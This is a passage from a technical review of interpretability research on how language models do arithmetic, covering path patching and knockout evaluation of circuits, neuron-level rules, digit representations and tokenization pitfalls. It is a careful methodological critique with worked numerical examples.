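The last change can greatly affect the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

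Knocking out connections at specific positions best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, but it gave a median score well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Papers that report an average for an arithmetic circuit should also report the spread, and perhaps the worst cases.

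Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of knockout partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

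Studies of arithmetic also differ in which prompts they average over to knock out a head. Nikankin and colleagues use arithmetic prompts, so the average preserves the signal from a head that only marks the prompt as a calculation, and the circuit can leave that head out. Zhang and colleagues use sentences without a calculation, which removes the signal. The two methods could give different scores for the same circuit in the same model.

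### Completeness and the components a search misses

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If two heads both carry 68 and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. A researcher can find the omission by knocking out the included head in both the circuit and the full model, because the circuit then fails while the model still works.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a general test. Let L be the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model and K any set of components in the circuit. The incompleteness score is

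| L(C without K) − L(M without K) |

and it should be small for every K. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, such sets, so they could test only a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues did not explain why they mattered.

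They also tested a simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for their own circuit, so the simpler circuit would have looked better if judged on faithfulness alone. But knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete.

Some of the missing heads were backup heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching search with those heads knocked out and selected eight heads that now had the largest direct effects. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while the others had less consistent roles, such as copying both names. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model developed backups because its training used dropout, which disables random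 parts of the network, but they did not test this.

An ordinary search can miss backup heads because it patches one head at a time while the main heads still work. To find them in an arithmetic circuit, researchers would knock out the heads that carry the operands and then search again. If accuracy stays high after the knockout, the circuit is almost certainly incomplete.

A search can also miss heads that work against the correct answer, like the two in GPT-2 small, because patching them increases the logit difference. Zhang and colleagues also found heads with negative effects in Llama 2, but they count a head as key only if patching it lowers the correct logit, which excludes these heads.

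Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference can make a circuit outperform the model. If one head adds 5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, the model's logit difference is 4, but a circuit with only the first head has a difference of 5 and a faithfulness of 125%. If one head adds 1 and another subtracts 1, omitting both would not change the score.

### Minimality and circuit size

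A circuit that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, so a researcher also has to check for unnecessary components. Removing one head at a time can make a useful head look unnecessary, because a backup can make up for its loss. So for each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. They found such a set for every head in their circuit, but even then, removing some of the heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

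*MIB* combines faithfulness and size in a single measure, which makes it possible to compare search methods. Each method ranks the connections in the model, and the benchmark builds ten circuits from the ranking, with between 0.1% and 100% of all connections. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

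with both integrals running from 0 to 1. A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) is good, while the best CMD (circuit-model distance) is 0. The circuit with a faithfulness of 125% would improve its method's CPR but worsen its CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do well and CMD for explaining its whole algorithm.

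The arithmetic task consists of adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, phrased in six ways. The benchmark ranks methods on this task only for Llama 3.1 8B, because the tokenizers of its Gemma and Qwen models split numbers into digits.

| Method | CMD on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections, averaged over several steps | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.01 |
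| The same, with average values instead of counterfactual ones | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, averaged over several steps | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes, which compare outputs with later inputs and do not intervene | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.28 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 |

Whole components score low partly because *MIB* counts each one as including all its outgoing connections, so these circuits can't be as small as circuits made of individually chosen connections. The averages may also do worse than counterfactual values because the benchmark tests the circuits with counterfactual values.

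A method can have a CMD of 0.00 even if its smallest circuits fail, because those circuits cover very little of the scale from 0 to 1. For example, a method would still score 0.00 if its circuits failed completely with up to 0.2% of the connections and worked perfectly from 0.5%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing even with half the connections would score 0.75.

Exact patching of every connection is the closest method in the benchmark to path patching, but it was too slow to run on arithmetic. On the Mary and John task, it had the best score for GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, where the best method scored 0.01. Measuring each effect exactly therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit. *MIB* suggests two reasons for this. The exact method was run on fewer prompts because it is slow, and measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of knocking out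 many together.

Newer methods have little room to improve on arithmetic tasks by this measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, another attribution method, on the five Llama 3.1 tasks. The best RelP variant had the lowest CMD on three of them and the second-lowest on the other two.

### Random controls

A large drop in accuracy after a knockout could simply mean that the model is fragile. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues knocked out increasing numbers of heads in Llama 2 7B. Accuracy fell by about 70% when they removed heads in order of their path patching effects, and the ten highest-ranked heads alone produced a drop of 69%. Removing heads in random order changed accuracy by no more than about 2%.

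The comparison with random heads rules out that the model is simply fragile to losing any heads, but it is an easy test. Fewer than 5% of the heads are key heads, so ten random heads contain less than half a key head on average. Heads from the same middle layers, or heads that attend to numbers but have small effects, would make a harder test. The knockouts also show only that the model needs the key heads, not that they are enough. Testing that requires knocking out everything else and checking whether the model can still do the arithmetic.

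*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* shows how to use stricter controls, though its task is not arithmetic. The prompt contains groups of three tokens in which the third always repeats the first, and the model must complete a new group. It often fails when the prompt has only one example. The study copies the outputs of the circuit's heads from a ten-example prompt, called the donor, into the one-example prompt and measures how much accuracy improves.

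| Heads patched | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% |
| All heads in the circuit | 87.5% | 94.5% |
| The same number of random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| Only the heads thought to carry the rule | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| The same rule heads, from a donor with different tokens | 54.0% | 83.0% |

In Llama, patching random heads raised accuracy by seven points, so comparing the circuit only with the unpatched model would have exaggerated its effect. The donor with different tokens follows the same rule as the prompt being patched but shares no tokens with it, so any improvement must come from information about the rule. Changing the tokens made no difference in Llama but removed some of the benefit in Gemma, which suggests that the heads in Gemma also carry information about the particular tokens.

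The same idea would work for the head that reads the first operand in "226 - 68 =". Patching it from "226 + 17 =" should change almost nothing, while patching it from "21 - 68 =" should change the output a lot. A head that fails either test carries more than the first operand, or something else.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* also guards against heads that seem important by chance. If a researcher tests each of 1,024 heads at the usual 5% level, about 51 will pass even if none has a real effect. The study instead flips the sign of all the scores from randomly chosen prompt pairs, averages the scores for each head, and records the largest average. It repeats this 5,000 times and counts a head as significant only if its original average exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima, which keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%.

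### Transfer to other prompts

Path patching could find heads that matter only for the templates used in the search. Zhang and colleagues therefore knocked out the same key heads on SVAMP, a published set of short word problems, and accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%. In one of their examples, Danny has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more. The intact model begins its answer with 6, the first digit of 65, but with the heads knocked out it begins with 5. In another, a war starts in 1723 and lasts 5 years, and the knockout changes the last digit of the final year from 8 to 3. Both wrong digits appear in the prompt, so the damaged model may be copying part of an operand instead of adding, though two examples can't establish this.

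Their search on GSM8K had found six of the same top ten heads, while two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 on average. Zhang and colleagues then knocked out the shared heads and the remaining four separately:

| Heads knocked out | Their own prompts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Six on both lists | −56% | −52% |
| Four only on the GSM8K list | −2% | −26% |

Disabling all ten GSM8K heads lowers accuracy on GSM8K by 65%. These losses are presumably relative, since Llama 2 7B normally solves only 14.6% of GSM8K. The results suggest that the shared heads help with the calculation in both settings, while the other four, which attend mainly to ordinary text, help with something that only the word problems require.

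This also helps explain an apparent conflict with Mamidanna and colleagues, whose restricted version of Llama 3 8B failed on nearly all word problems. The heads that carry operands may be necessary for a word problem but not sufficient, because the model also has to determine which numbers and operations to use.

### Damage to unrelated abilities

A circuit's components are probably not specific to arithmetic if knocking them out makes the model worse at everything. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with the circuit knocked out on the humanities questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Its score fell from 42.9% to 42.6%, so the knockout left general language ability almost intact.

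But the humanities questions are very different from sums. The key heads might carry numbers for any purpose, in which case knocking them out would also harm tasks such as repeating a number from the prompt or recalling a date. Such tasks are a better control because they have numerical answers but require no calculation, and Stolfo and colleagues included some when they patched GPT-J. If the model could still do them without the key heads, the case that those heads are specific to arithmetic would be much stronger.

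### Fine-tuning only the selected heads

For another kind of evidence, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on four sets of maths problems, once updating all its parameters and once updating only the 32 highest-ranked heads, which contain about 1% of the parameters.

| Test | Before training | All parameters | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6% | 24.6% | 27.4% |
| AddSub | 30.5% | 53.7% | 50.6% |
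| SingleEq | 65.4% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| SVAMP | 34.7% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| MMLU | 46.0% | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| CSQA (general knowledge) | 59.8% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

Training only the selected heads gave better results on three of the four maths tests and avoided the losses on the general ones. This is useful for improving a model with little compute, but it is weak evidence that the search found the right heads, because the reported comparisons don't include training 32 random heads. Updating a small part of a model might preserve its general abilities wherever that part is, and other heads might have improved the maths scores as much.

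Varying the number of trained heads doesn't show whether the circuit is the right one either. Training only the top eight raised the GSM8K score to 25.4%, and training 64 raised it to 27.3%, slightly less than training 32 did. The small gain from lower-ranked heads could mean that the ranking is good, or that any small set of heads has enough parameters to learn from this training data. Training every MLP layer along with the 32 heads raised the GSM8K score to 29.2% but lowered the MMLU score to 43.9%.

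Even if training the selected heads worked better than training random ones, this would show only that the selected heads are a good place to change the model. Training can give a head a new role, so an improvement afterwards doesn't establish what the head did before. The knockouts are better evidence of a head's original role because they test the model as it was during the search.

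## Dividing the MLP layers into arithmetic sub-circuits

Patching a whole MLP layer changes all of its neurons, and in Llama 3 8B each layer has 14,336 of them. A large effect at the last position shows that the layer helps to produce 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but not how, because very different computations would have the same effect. The layer might contain memorised differences, subtract one digit at a time, or estimate the size of the answer and then work out the last digit. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have patched single neurons and groups of neurons.

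Patching a neuron follows the same procedure as patching a layer. Replacing neuron n's activation a_n with its counterfactual value a′_n changes the layer's output by (a′_n − a_n) v_n, where v_n is the neuron's output vector. The last 16 layers of Llama 3 8B contain 229,376 neurons, so testing each one at the last position takes that many patched runs per prompt pair, compared with 16 for whole layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, judged that patching every neuron in GPT-J would take too much compute, so they ranked the neurons with attribution patching instead.

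### Rules for single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues patched individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and found that very few had a large effect. For each operator, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each of 16 middle and late layers, or 3,200 in total, and set the other neurons in those layers to their average activations. The circuit remained highly faithful with only these neurons, roughly 1.5% of each layer.

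They write that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, which seems too high. The figure apparently comes from comparing the operators in pairs. On average, the neurons that two operators share make up 54% of their combined set. If two sets of 3,200 share s neurons, then s / (6,400 − s) = 0.54, so s is about 2,240, or 70% of each set. This means about 30% of one operator's neurons are missing from another operator's set, and the share that no other operator uses can't be larger than that.

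Many of these neurons follow simple rules, several of which apply to "226 - 68 =". In the first MLP layer, neuron 7101 activates for numbers above 100, such as 226, and neuron 8969 for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. After attention heads bring information about both operands to the "=" token, some neurons at that token still respond to only one operand, for example by activating when the first is even. Their outputs often provide a feature for later layers instead of favouring particular answers. Other neurons respond to both operands and favour answers directly. For example, neuron 12439 of layer 24 activates for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

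It takes a few rules of this kind to identify 158. Suppose three more neurons follow the invented rules below, and each of the four neurons adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its rule.

| Rule | 157 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
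| Total | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The logit of 158 ends up one unit higher than the logit of 168. Without the last rule, the two would tie. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics because the rules are unrelated and each contributes only a little.

To measure how common such rules are, they recorded every neuron's activation on sums with operands from 0 to 300. For a rule that applies to k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted how many fitted the rule. For neurons that favour answers directly, they ranked the prompts by the activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. They classified a neuron as following the rule if more than 60% of its k prompts fitted, and 91% of the top neurons followed at least one rule.

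This threshold is easier to meet for broad rules than for narrow ones. Results between 150 and 180 occur in about 9% of the subtraction prompts, so an overlap of 60% is far above chance. But the first operand is even in about half of all prompts, so a neuron with only a weak preference for even numbers could meet the threshold. Running the same classification on randomly chosen neurons would help interpret the 91%.

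The causal tests are more convincing. Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that don't. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the prompts that fit, and usually by less on the others. They attribute the moderate drop to other rules that apply to the same prompt, and to neurons that stay inactive on some prompts that fit their rule.

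They then knocked out neurons from several of the rules that apply to each prompt. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less. This is a strict control because the randomly chosen neurons also matter for arithmetic. The result was similar at every stage of training they examined, so the rules don't seem to replace an earlier mechanism.

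The rules explain less about the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answers correctly with 50 that it answers incorrectly. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the incorrectly answered prompts, but these neurons contributed slightly less to the logit of the correct answer.

### Neuron groups for digit positions

Baeumel and colleagues looked for structure beyond a collection of separate rules, and proposed that the MLP layers contain one group of neurons for each digit of the result. In 347 + 231, one group would handle 7 + 1, another 4 + 3 and another 3 + 2. They tested this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all represent three-digit numbers as single tokens.

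To find the units group, they sorted prompts by the pair of digits in the units position, so that 347 + 231 and 237 + 361 fall into the same class. They then computed a Fisher score for each neuron:

F = Σ_c n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ_c n_c σ_c²

Here n_c is the number of prompts in class c, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that class, and μ is the mean over all prompts. The score is high if the activation varies a lot between classes but little within them. For two classes of equal size with means of 3 and 1 and a variance of 1 each, the score is 1. Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and report the best one for each group.

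The Fisher score is only correlational, so they also swapped each group's activations between prompts, as in the example where 578 becomes 573. For Llama 3 8B, they swapped them at the last position in layers 15 or 16 to 24. Each test used 200 pairs of prompts that share one operand and differ in every digit of the other. This table shows how often the model's answer changed in exactly the intended digit when the second operand differed:

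| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The rates were similar when the first operand differed, ranging from 3.5% to 58.5%.

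Baeumel and colleagues emphasise that the other digits hardly change, but the probabilities they report are less clear-cut. When they swapped the units group during addition in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and the six other combinations of the two results' digits gained 18 in total. The remaining 30 points must have gone to outputs with at least one digit that matches neither result. The swap therefore often disturbs the calculation instead of cleanly replacing one digit.

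The groups are also very large, covering an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each layer studied in Llama 3 8B. That is about 8,600 neurons per layer, 43 times the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues needed for a whole sum. The two studies selected neurons differently. A neuron can have a high Fisher score because it distinguishes 7 + 1 from other digit pairs, without noticeably affecting the answer.

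The swaps support the claim that the units group as a whole influences the units digit, since a random group of the same size would be unlikely to change that digit so selectively. But they don't show that each neuron in the group is needed, and if 200 neurons per layer are enough for addition, most of the 8,600 probably aren't. It is therefore safer to call these neurons candidates for a sub-circuit rather than a circuit. Removing them in order of their causal effect, and repeating the swap after each step, would show how small the sub-circuit can be.

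Baeumel and colleagues also report that addition and subtraction use mostly different neurons. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the two operations share 19% in the units group, 9.2% in the tens group and 19.8% in the hundreds group. This seems to conflict with the 70% overlap derived above, although the selection methods differ. Some of the lists may also be incomplete. In layer 16, the tens groups for the two operations share 4 neurons whether the lists are capped at 50 neurons or 1,000, while two random lists of 1,000 would share about 70. One of the lists may have had too few neurons above the threshold to reach the larger cap.

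### What happens to the carry

Independent digit groups need some way to handle carries to add correctly. Baeumel and colleagues selected their groups using only sums without carries, then tested what happens when a swap introduces one. They copied the units group's activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the group also transmitted the carry, or 572 if it provided only the units digit.

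The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. A similar test on the tens group, with activations from 347 + 482 = 829, favoured 528 over 628. They conclude that the digit groups work largely independently and that other components probably handle the carry.

This result is less surprising because the neurons were selected using prompts without carries. A neuron that responds only to carries wouldn't respond to those prompts, so the Fisher score couldn't have placed it in any group. The test shows that the selected groups don't transmit the carry, but not which components do or whether they form a separate sub-circuit.

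### Digits and circles

The neuron groups would make sense if the model represented each number digit by digit. Levy and Geva first looked for signs of this in the errors of Llama 3 8B in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024). When the model added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit. A model that handled numbers as noisy quantities would probably miss by small amounts, such as answering 834 when the sum is 833.

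They then trained probes that map the digit t to a point on a circle:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

A set of probes, one per digit, recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which splits numbers into single digits. A single circular probe for the number's whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time. In most bases other than 10, accuracy was 20% or less.

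To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the point for one digit to the opposite side of its circle. This adds 5 to the digit, modulo 10, so changing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model output exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and came close in about half. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles have a causal role. But most edits did not produce the exact number intended, and adding zero requires little more than copying, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the model adds.

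Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a related representation that isn't divided strictly into digits. They model a number a as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods T:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This uses nine quantities. On a circle with period 10, for example, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 36°. The number 36 is at 216°, the same point as 6, and 59 is at 324°, the same point as 9. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the point for 5. Adding angles gives the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95 without a separate step for the carry. The circle with period 100 does the same for the last two digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers.

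To test the representation by patching, they ran GPT-J on a prompt with the wrong first operand and replaced the state at that operand with the helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's actual state for the right operand. The best general-purpose nine-dimensional summary, from principal component analysis, raised it by 6.13. But for multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than this summary (5.16 against 6.65), so GPT-J probably represents numbers in other ways too.

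Path patching helped divide the MLP layers by function. In layers 14 to 18, most of an MLP layer's total effect passed through later components, and the helix for a + b matched the layer's output increasingly well. From layer 19 on, a larger share of the effect went directly to the logits. The researchers conclude that the earlier layers build the helix for the sum and the later ones turn that helix into an answer. This agrees with the contrast that Stolfo and colleagues found between layers 14 to 17 and layers 19 and 20.

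Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed all but about 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons at their average values, and the model still solved 80% of the prompts. Waves with the same four periods fit the inputs of the remaining 1% well. When they replaced those inputs with the fitted waves, the neurons retained roughly 75% of their performance.

The central step of the algorithm is still missing. Two helices could produce a third through the identity

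cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. They also found weaker causal evidence for the helix of the sum in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B.

### Digit directions that depend on other digits

Yan studied how Llama 3 8B represents the result at the last position, after attention has brought in the operands. To find a direction for the tens digit 5, Yan took sums with the same hundreds digit, averaged the states of those with a 5 in the tens place, and subtracted the average state of the others. If the model is about to answer 423, subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for 5 should change the answer to 453.

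Such edits work when the directions come from sums with the same hundreds digit, here 4, but mostly fail when the hundreds digit differs. The directions for the units digit similarly depend on the tens digit. The average cosine similarity between matching units directions from sums with different tens digits falls from 0.94 in layer 17 to 0.41 in layer 28.

Yan then rotated the directions from one context to fit those from another. After rotation, the similarity was at least 0.99 and most of the edits worked again, while random rotations didn't help. Yan interprets this as evidence that the model uses one digit system that rotates with the next-higher digit.

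The evidence for a shared system is weaker than it looks. A rotation preserves angles, so a good fit shows only that the angles between the digits' directions are similar in both contexts. If the ten directions were evenly spread in each context, a rotation could always match them. Yan also fitted the rotations to the target context's own directions, so the rotated directions were nearly identical to directions already known to work. Fitting a rotation to nine digits and using it to predict the tenth would be a better test. The failure of the unrotated directions doesn't depend on the fit, and it is better evidence that the model's representation of one digit depends on another.

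### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic has studied addition in its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Baeumel and colleagues summarise the result as two pathways, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its units digit. According to a review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, some parts of the model work like entries in a lookup table. One of these parts responds to operands ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

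If the model estimates that 36 + 59 is between 90 and 99 and computes that the last digit is 5, the answer can only be 95. Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate has to be accurate to within about five. If it is, the model doesn't need to compute the carry separately, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

These pathways consist of learned features rather than neurons. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains that researchers first train a more interpretable component to approximate the MLP layers, then trace the computation in the resulting replacement model. The pathways may therefore miss anything the approximation leaves out. Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

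*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* offers some support from an open-weights model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It looked for similar features among the model's neurons, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found neurons that track the units digit of the sum, such as neuron 10677 of layer 21, and others that track its tens digit after any carry, such as neuron 9549 of layer 28.

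### Which accounts are compatible

Some of these accounts describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that activates for results ending in 8 follows a rule, could belong to a units group, and has a period of 10. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the rules are fragments of their digit groups. They examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons per group in each layer and found, for example, that a neuron for even results belonged to the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 to the hundreds group. But not every rule fits:

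| Rule for the result | Fits a single digit group | Fits the helix |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in 8 | Yes, units | Yes, period 10 |
| Is even | Yes, units | Yes, period 2 |
| Is between 900 and 999 | Yes, hundreds | Partly, through the straight line |
| Is between 150 and 180 | No, depends on hundreds and tens | Partly, through period 100 and the line |
| Leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 | No, depends on every digit | No |

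The last kind of rule is probably real, because Nikankin and colleagues kept divisors such as 7, 11 and 13 in their list of rules and excluded larger ones that no neuron matched. If neurons with such rules have large effects, neither the digit groups nor the helix can be a complete account.

The digit circles and the helix represent the units digit in the same way but the tens digit differently. On a circle for the tens digit, 30 and 39 are at the same point and 40 is 36° away. The helix instead has a circle with period 100, on which 39 is 3.6° from 40 and 32.4° from 30. Comparing the model's states for these three numbers would show which description fits better, though a model could use both.

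The clearest conflict is over whether the model calculates each digit independently. Yan's results count against full independence, at least in how the model represents the answer, and so does the pathway that estimates the size of the whole sum. One simple test would compare the tens group's activations for 43 + 32 and 47 + 35. The tens digits are 4 and 3 in both sums, but the results are 75 and 82. The activations should be nearly the same if the group only adds the tens digits, and should differ if it represents the tens digit of the result. Neuron 9549 suggests that the carry is already included by layer 28, but the groups that Baeumel and colleagues swapped end at layer 24, so they might represent an earlier stage.

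It is also unclear whether these neurons carry out an algorithm or a collection of unrelated rules. The Clock algorithm would apply one systematic operation to all pairs of numbers, while a bag of heuristics could work well on some pairs and poorly on others. The model could also be using the rules to approximate the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. The answer may also differ between models, since their evidence for the Clock is strongest in GPT-J and most of the evidence for digit groups comes from Llama 3.

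The results could also depend on tokenization. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a similar analysis might lead to different conclusions in models that give each digit its own token. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that Gemma 2 needs extra steps to combine a number's separate digits before it can add.

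## Operands of several tokens: why the search breaks down

Llama 3 receives "347 + 231 =" as four tokens. Gemma 2, which gives every digit its own token, receives eight. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently led to better arithmetic. But they make path patching harder, because patching one token no longer means patching one number. Some of the resulting problems arise in every causally masked transformer, while others depend on how a particular model handles its digits, which only experiments can settle.

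### Positions that do not correspond

Patching copies an activation from a position in one prompt to the corresponding position in another. In a digit-tokenized model, 47 + 31 and 347 + 231 have no full set of corresponding positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 31 = | 4 | 7 | + | 3 | 1 | = | | |
| 347 + 231 = | 3 | 4 | 7 | + | 2 | 3 | 1 | = |

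A script that copies the activations at position 3 from the first prompt into the second replaces the activations of a 7 with those of a plus sign. Counting positions from the end aligns the equals signs and the last two digits of the second operand, but it also aligns the plus sign of the shorter prompt with the 2 of 231. Prompts of equal length can still be misaligned. Counting the equals sign, 47 + 231 and 347 + 31 both have seven tokens, but the plus sign is third in one and fourth in the other.

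This follows from the tokenizer alone, and it affects knockouts as well as patching. If a researcher averages each component's output at each position over sums of different lengths, the average at position 3 mixes outputs from digits with outputs from plus signs.

Token positions can differ even between models that give each digit its own token. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, the number 10 takes two tokens in Gemma 2 but three in Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5, which put a separate space token before it.

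In the first round of path patching, the operands can have different lengths because the receiver is the logits and the search covers only the last position, which is "=" in both prompts. Different lengths become a problem in the next round, when the receiver is a key or value at one of the operands.

A researcher could also ignore positions and give each component a single score. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing automatic methods for finding circuits do this, treating a component as equally relevant at every position. A head that reads the hundreds digit at "=" and does something unrelated at "7" would then get one score for both. The paper instead matches spans of tokens that have the same role in different prompts.

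### Place value under the causal mask

If 3, 34 and 347 follow the same text, the tokens up to and including the "3" are identical. In any model with a causal mask, the state at "3" is therefore the same for all three numbers in every layer.

Suppose a researcher replaces the state at "3" in 347 + 231 with the state at "5" from 547 + 231. The patch would be the same if it came from 5 + 231 or 54 + 231. It changes the first digit from 3 to 5, which adds 200 to 347 but would add only 20 to 34 and 2 to 3. A large effect at this position therefore shows that a component carries the first digit, but doesn't show that it carries the value 300.

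Solved examples at the start of the prompt don't change the argument. Baeumel and colleagues began each prompt with a sum such as "157 + 431 = 588;", so on reading "3", the model might guess that two more digits will follow, but it would make the same guess whether the full number was 3 or 34.

The model has to determine the place value at a later position. Even at the "7", the place value is uncertain, because the number could continue as 3472. The first operand's length is certain only at the plus sign, and the second operand's only at "=".

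A model could do this in at least two ways. It could keep a running value, with 3 at the first digit, 10 × 3 + 4 = 34 at the second and 10 × 34 + 7 = 347 at the third. Or it could leave the digits where they are and let different heads at "=" read different places, for example by counting back from the plus sign. In the second case, a digit's place value depends on where a head attends, which its queries and keys determine. Patching the head's value input at "3" would change which digit it copies, but not the digit's place value. Both mechanisms are hypothetical, and the mask allows either.

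### Operands that are neither number

A later digit can attend to the earlier ones, so its state may contain information about them. Take 347 + 231 = 578 as the reference and 526 + 231 = 757 as the counterfactual. A researcher replaces the whole state at "7", in some middle layer, with the state at "6". The first two positions still hold 3 and 4, while the third now holds a 6 that may bring along the 5 and 2 before it. The number the model then adds depends on where later components get each digit:

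| Hundreds digit comes from | Tens digit comes from | First operand becomes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own token | Its own token | 346 | 577 |
| Its own token | The last digit's token | 326 | 557 |
| The last digit's token | Its own token | 546 | 777 |
| The last digit's token | The last digit's token | 526 | 757 |

Only the last row transfers the counterfactual operand. In the first two rows, the first digit of the answer is still 5, so a measure based on the first answer token would probably show little effect.

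Path patching can create the same conflict inside a single state. If the sender is a head that copies the tens digit to the "7", its counterfactual output indicates a 2, while the output of every frozen head still indicates a 4.

Whether such mixtures occur depends on how much of the number the state at its last token contains. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) trained probes to recover every token of a two- to six-token number from that state. The probes identified the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, but their accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. This evidence is only correlational.

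There is causal evidence that language models turn the pieces of a word into one representation, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes early evidence for this process, including neurons that respond to "Libertarian" even though the tokenizer splits it into "Libert" and "arian".

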